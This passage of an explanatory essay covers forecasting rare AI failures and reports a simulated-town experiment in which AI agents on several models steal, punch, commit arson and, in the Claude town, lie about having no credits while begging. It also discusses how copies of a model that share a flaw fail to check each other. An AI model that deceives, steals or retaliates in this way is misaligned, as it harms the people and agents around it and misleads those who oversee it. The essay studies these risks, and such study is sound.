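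Jones and colleagues checked forecasts across at most three orders of magnitude and assumed that later queries would be of the same kind as those in the test. The 1,000 copies take 8 million actions a day, so a one-day forecast from 1,000 test cases would have to cover almost four orders of magnitude.

The assumption about the kind of query can also fail. When Schwarzer and Niekum applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic, it under-predicted the highest risk for all eleven models they tested. They measured a mild risk, the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word, but their explanation would also apply to worse failures. If a dangerous kind of prompt is too rare to appear in the test, the line describes only the other prompts.

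Their remedy is to train the model until its rare failures follow the line. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this training cut the squared forecasting error by a factor of about 60. It also reduced the worst-case risk about as much as training directly against that risk. The experiments were small, but they suggest that developers can change how predictably a model fails as well as how often.

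Other methods search for rare failures more efficiently. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes sampling from a deliberately less safe version of a model and correcting for the change. With 500 samples, this can estimate the probability of a harmful answer to a given query when that probability is around 1 in 10,000, which is still 5,000 times higher than a harmful share of 1 in 50 million.

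Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a series of more common ones. They select the worst fraction of a model's responses, vary the prompts that produced them, and repeat. If each round kept the worst tenth, eight rounds would reach events with a probability of 1 in 100 million. They used the method on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to study excessively long answers, not violence or fraud. Their estimates are for artificially generated prompts, and they warn against reading them as rates in real use.

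### Five simulated towns

Comparing models' values requires changing the model while keeping the setting the same. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment of this kind by the company Emergence AI. The researchers set up five simulated towns with ten AI agents each and planned to run each town for 15 days. Every town had the same roles, rules, starting resources and set of more than 120 tools. Agents had to earn credits to restore their energy, and they died if it ran out. The rules prohibited theft, violence and arson, but agents had tools to steal, punch each other and burn down buildings.

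Four towns each ran on a single model, and the fifth mixed all four models. The crime totals below come from *Emergence World*, Emergence AI's web page about the experiment, and the other figures come from the paper.

| Model | Crimes in its own town | Survivors out of 10 | Harmful share of actions in its own town | Harmful share in the mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 0% | 0.04% |
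| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The mixed town had 352 crimes and three survivors.

Crime totals alone are a poor guide to values. Gemini's town had nearly four times as many crimes as Grok's, but both averaged about 46 a day. Grok's total was lower because all its agents were dead after about four days. GPT-5-mini's agents committed only two crimes, but they neglected to keep themselves alive and died within a week.

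Claude's town had no crimes but the most confirmed deception. In 18 messages, agents claimed to have no credits when the town's ledger showed that they did, often while begging from one neighbour after another. The researchers confirmed 12 deceptive actions in the mixed town, 5 in Gemini's and 4 in Grok's. They counted a lie told to five agents as five, so the comparison is rough, but a model that never punches or steals may still be quite willing to lie.

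Activity and values can be compared more directly in the mixed town, where the two Claude agents took 8,168 actions and broke the rules 3 times, while the three Grok agents took 2,277 actions and broke them 10 times. If the Claude agents had broken the rules in 4.2% of their actions, which was Gemini's harmful share, they would have done so about 340 times. The paper's breakdown by agent covers 237 violations in this town, fewer than the 352 crimes reported on the web page, and neither source explains the difference.

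### How other agents changed behaviour

Grok's harmful share was about a tenth as large in the mixed town as in its own town. Akkil and colleagues suggest that more peaceful neighbours restrained it. Another possible explanation is that Grok's own town had more retaliation. On the first day there, one agent punched another, who hit back at once, and within 90 minutes they were making threats and stealing.

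One agent, a "risk researcher" called Kade, committed all three of the Claude agents' violations. A Gemini agent called Flora had burned down Kade's home twice and the public library twice. Kade threatened Flora once and stole from her twice. Emergence AI treats this as evidence that a safe agent can learn bad norms from others.

Kade's record alone is weak support for that. The agent in the same role in Claude's own town committed no violations in 1,826 actions, compared with Kade's 3 in 4,122. If both had the same underlying rate and their violations were independent, the agent in Claude's town would still have a clean record about a quarter of the time. The clean record of all ten agents in that town is better evidence that the setting mattered. Even so, Kade was retaliating against an arsonist rather than adopting arson as a way of life.

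Agents running on the same model also differed. The three Gemini agents in the mixed town had harmful shares of 0.6%, 3.1% and 7.8%. The one with the lowest share had instructions to create conflict, including through "physical confrontations". Developers therefore can't measure a model's harmful share once and apply the result everywhere.

The experiment has serious limitations. Emergence AI ran each town several times and reports that the overall pattern was consistent, but its detailed figures come from one run per town. Its instructions said that agents could gain influence by punching and intimidating others, but also that violence was criminal. Some of the crime may reflect how each model handled that contradiction. The company chose cheaper models rather than each developer's best, and it used a version of Grok that does not reason before acting. It presents the results as examples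 of what its platform can measure, not as causal claims about the models. Every town started with ten agents, so the experiment does not show how harm would change with 1,000.

### What each side can claim

The case for speed and scale is strongest when AI agents replace people. In the opening example, this replacement multiplies the number of actions by 50,000, while the large gap between the Gemini and Claude agents in the mixed town was only about a hundredfold. A clean record in a simulation also gives little protection at machine scale. After 1,826 actions without a violation, the share of harmful actions could still be as high as about 1 in 600, at 95% confidence.

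The case for values is strongest when someone has to choose between AI systems, because two models may run at similar speeds and still differ a hundredfold in how often they do harm. The four towns that each ran on a single model had the same tools and the same number of agents at the start, yet one had 683 crimes and another had none. This result also counts against the idea that models trained on human text will all turn to coercion when resources are scarce, since all four models had learned from such text and faced the same rules for earning energy.

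A disaster can depend on both the agents' values and their speed and scale. More scrupulous agents would not have attacked Hugging Face, and a single agent would have had no others to share the work with.

### When every copy has the same flaw

The formula for rare failures assumes independence, so it does not hold for copies that share a flaw. Suppose each of 1,000 copies has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing on any given day:

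| | Copies fail independently | All copies fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days with at least one failure | 63% | 0.1% |
| Days on which 10 or more copies fail | About one in 25,000 years | About one in 3 years |

If the copies manage prescriptions for a group of hospitals, a pharmacist can correct one mistake a day, but nobody could correct 1,000 in a day, so some patients would take the wrong drug. The hospitals would also have had no minor accidents to learn from during the long quiet period beforehand.

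Most real cases fall somewhere in between. If *ρ* is the correlation between any two copies' failures, the variance of the daily total is:

*np*(1 − *p*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

With 1,000 copies, a correlation of only 0.01 between their failures makes the variance in the number of failures about 11 times as large as it would be if the copies failed independently.

Shared flaws also make copies worse at checking each other. If an agent makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 decisions and an independent reviewer misses one such error in 1,000, an error gets through once in a million decisions. If the reviewer is a copy that shares the agent's flaw and misses every one of these errors, an error gets through once in 1,000 decisions. Similarly, testing 1,000 copies on one question may reveal little more than testing one.

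The simulated towns offer some evidence that agents running on the same model share tendencies. The risk researcher broke the rules in 0.07% of its actions when it ran on Claude in the mixed town, and in 3.6% when it ran on Grok in the Grok-only town. All ten GPT-5-mini agents died after failing to look after themselves, although they had different roles.

One advantage of using copies of a single model is that a developer who finds a flaw can repair it in all of them at once. Using several models makes it less likely that every agent will fail together, but it also adds each model's flaws. In the mixed town, two Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 violations in the paper's breakdown. An operator who can't tell which model has a dangerous flaw has good reason to use several. But if thorough tests show that one model is much safer than the rest, adding the others may do more harm than good.
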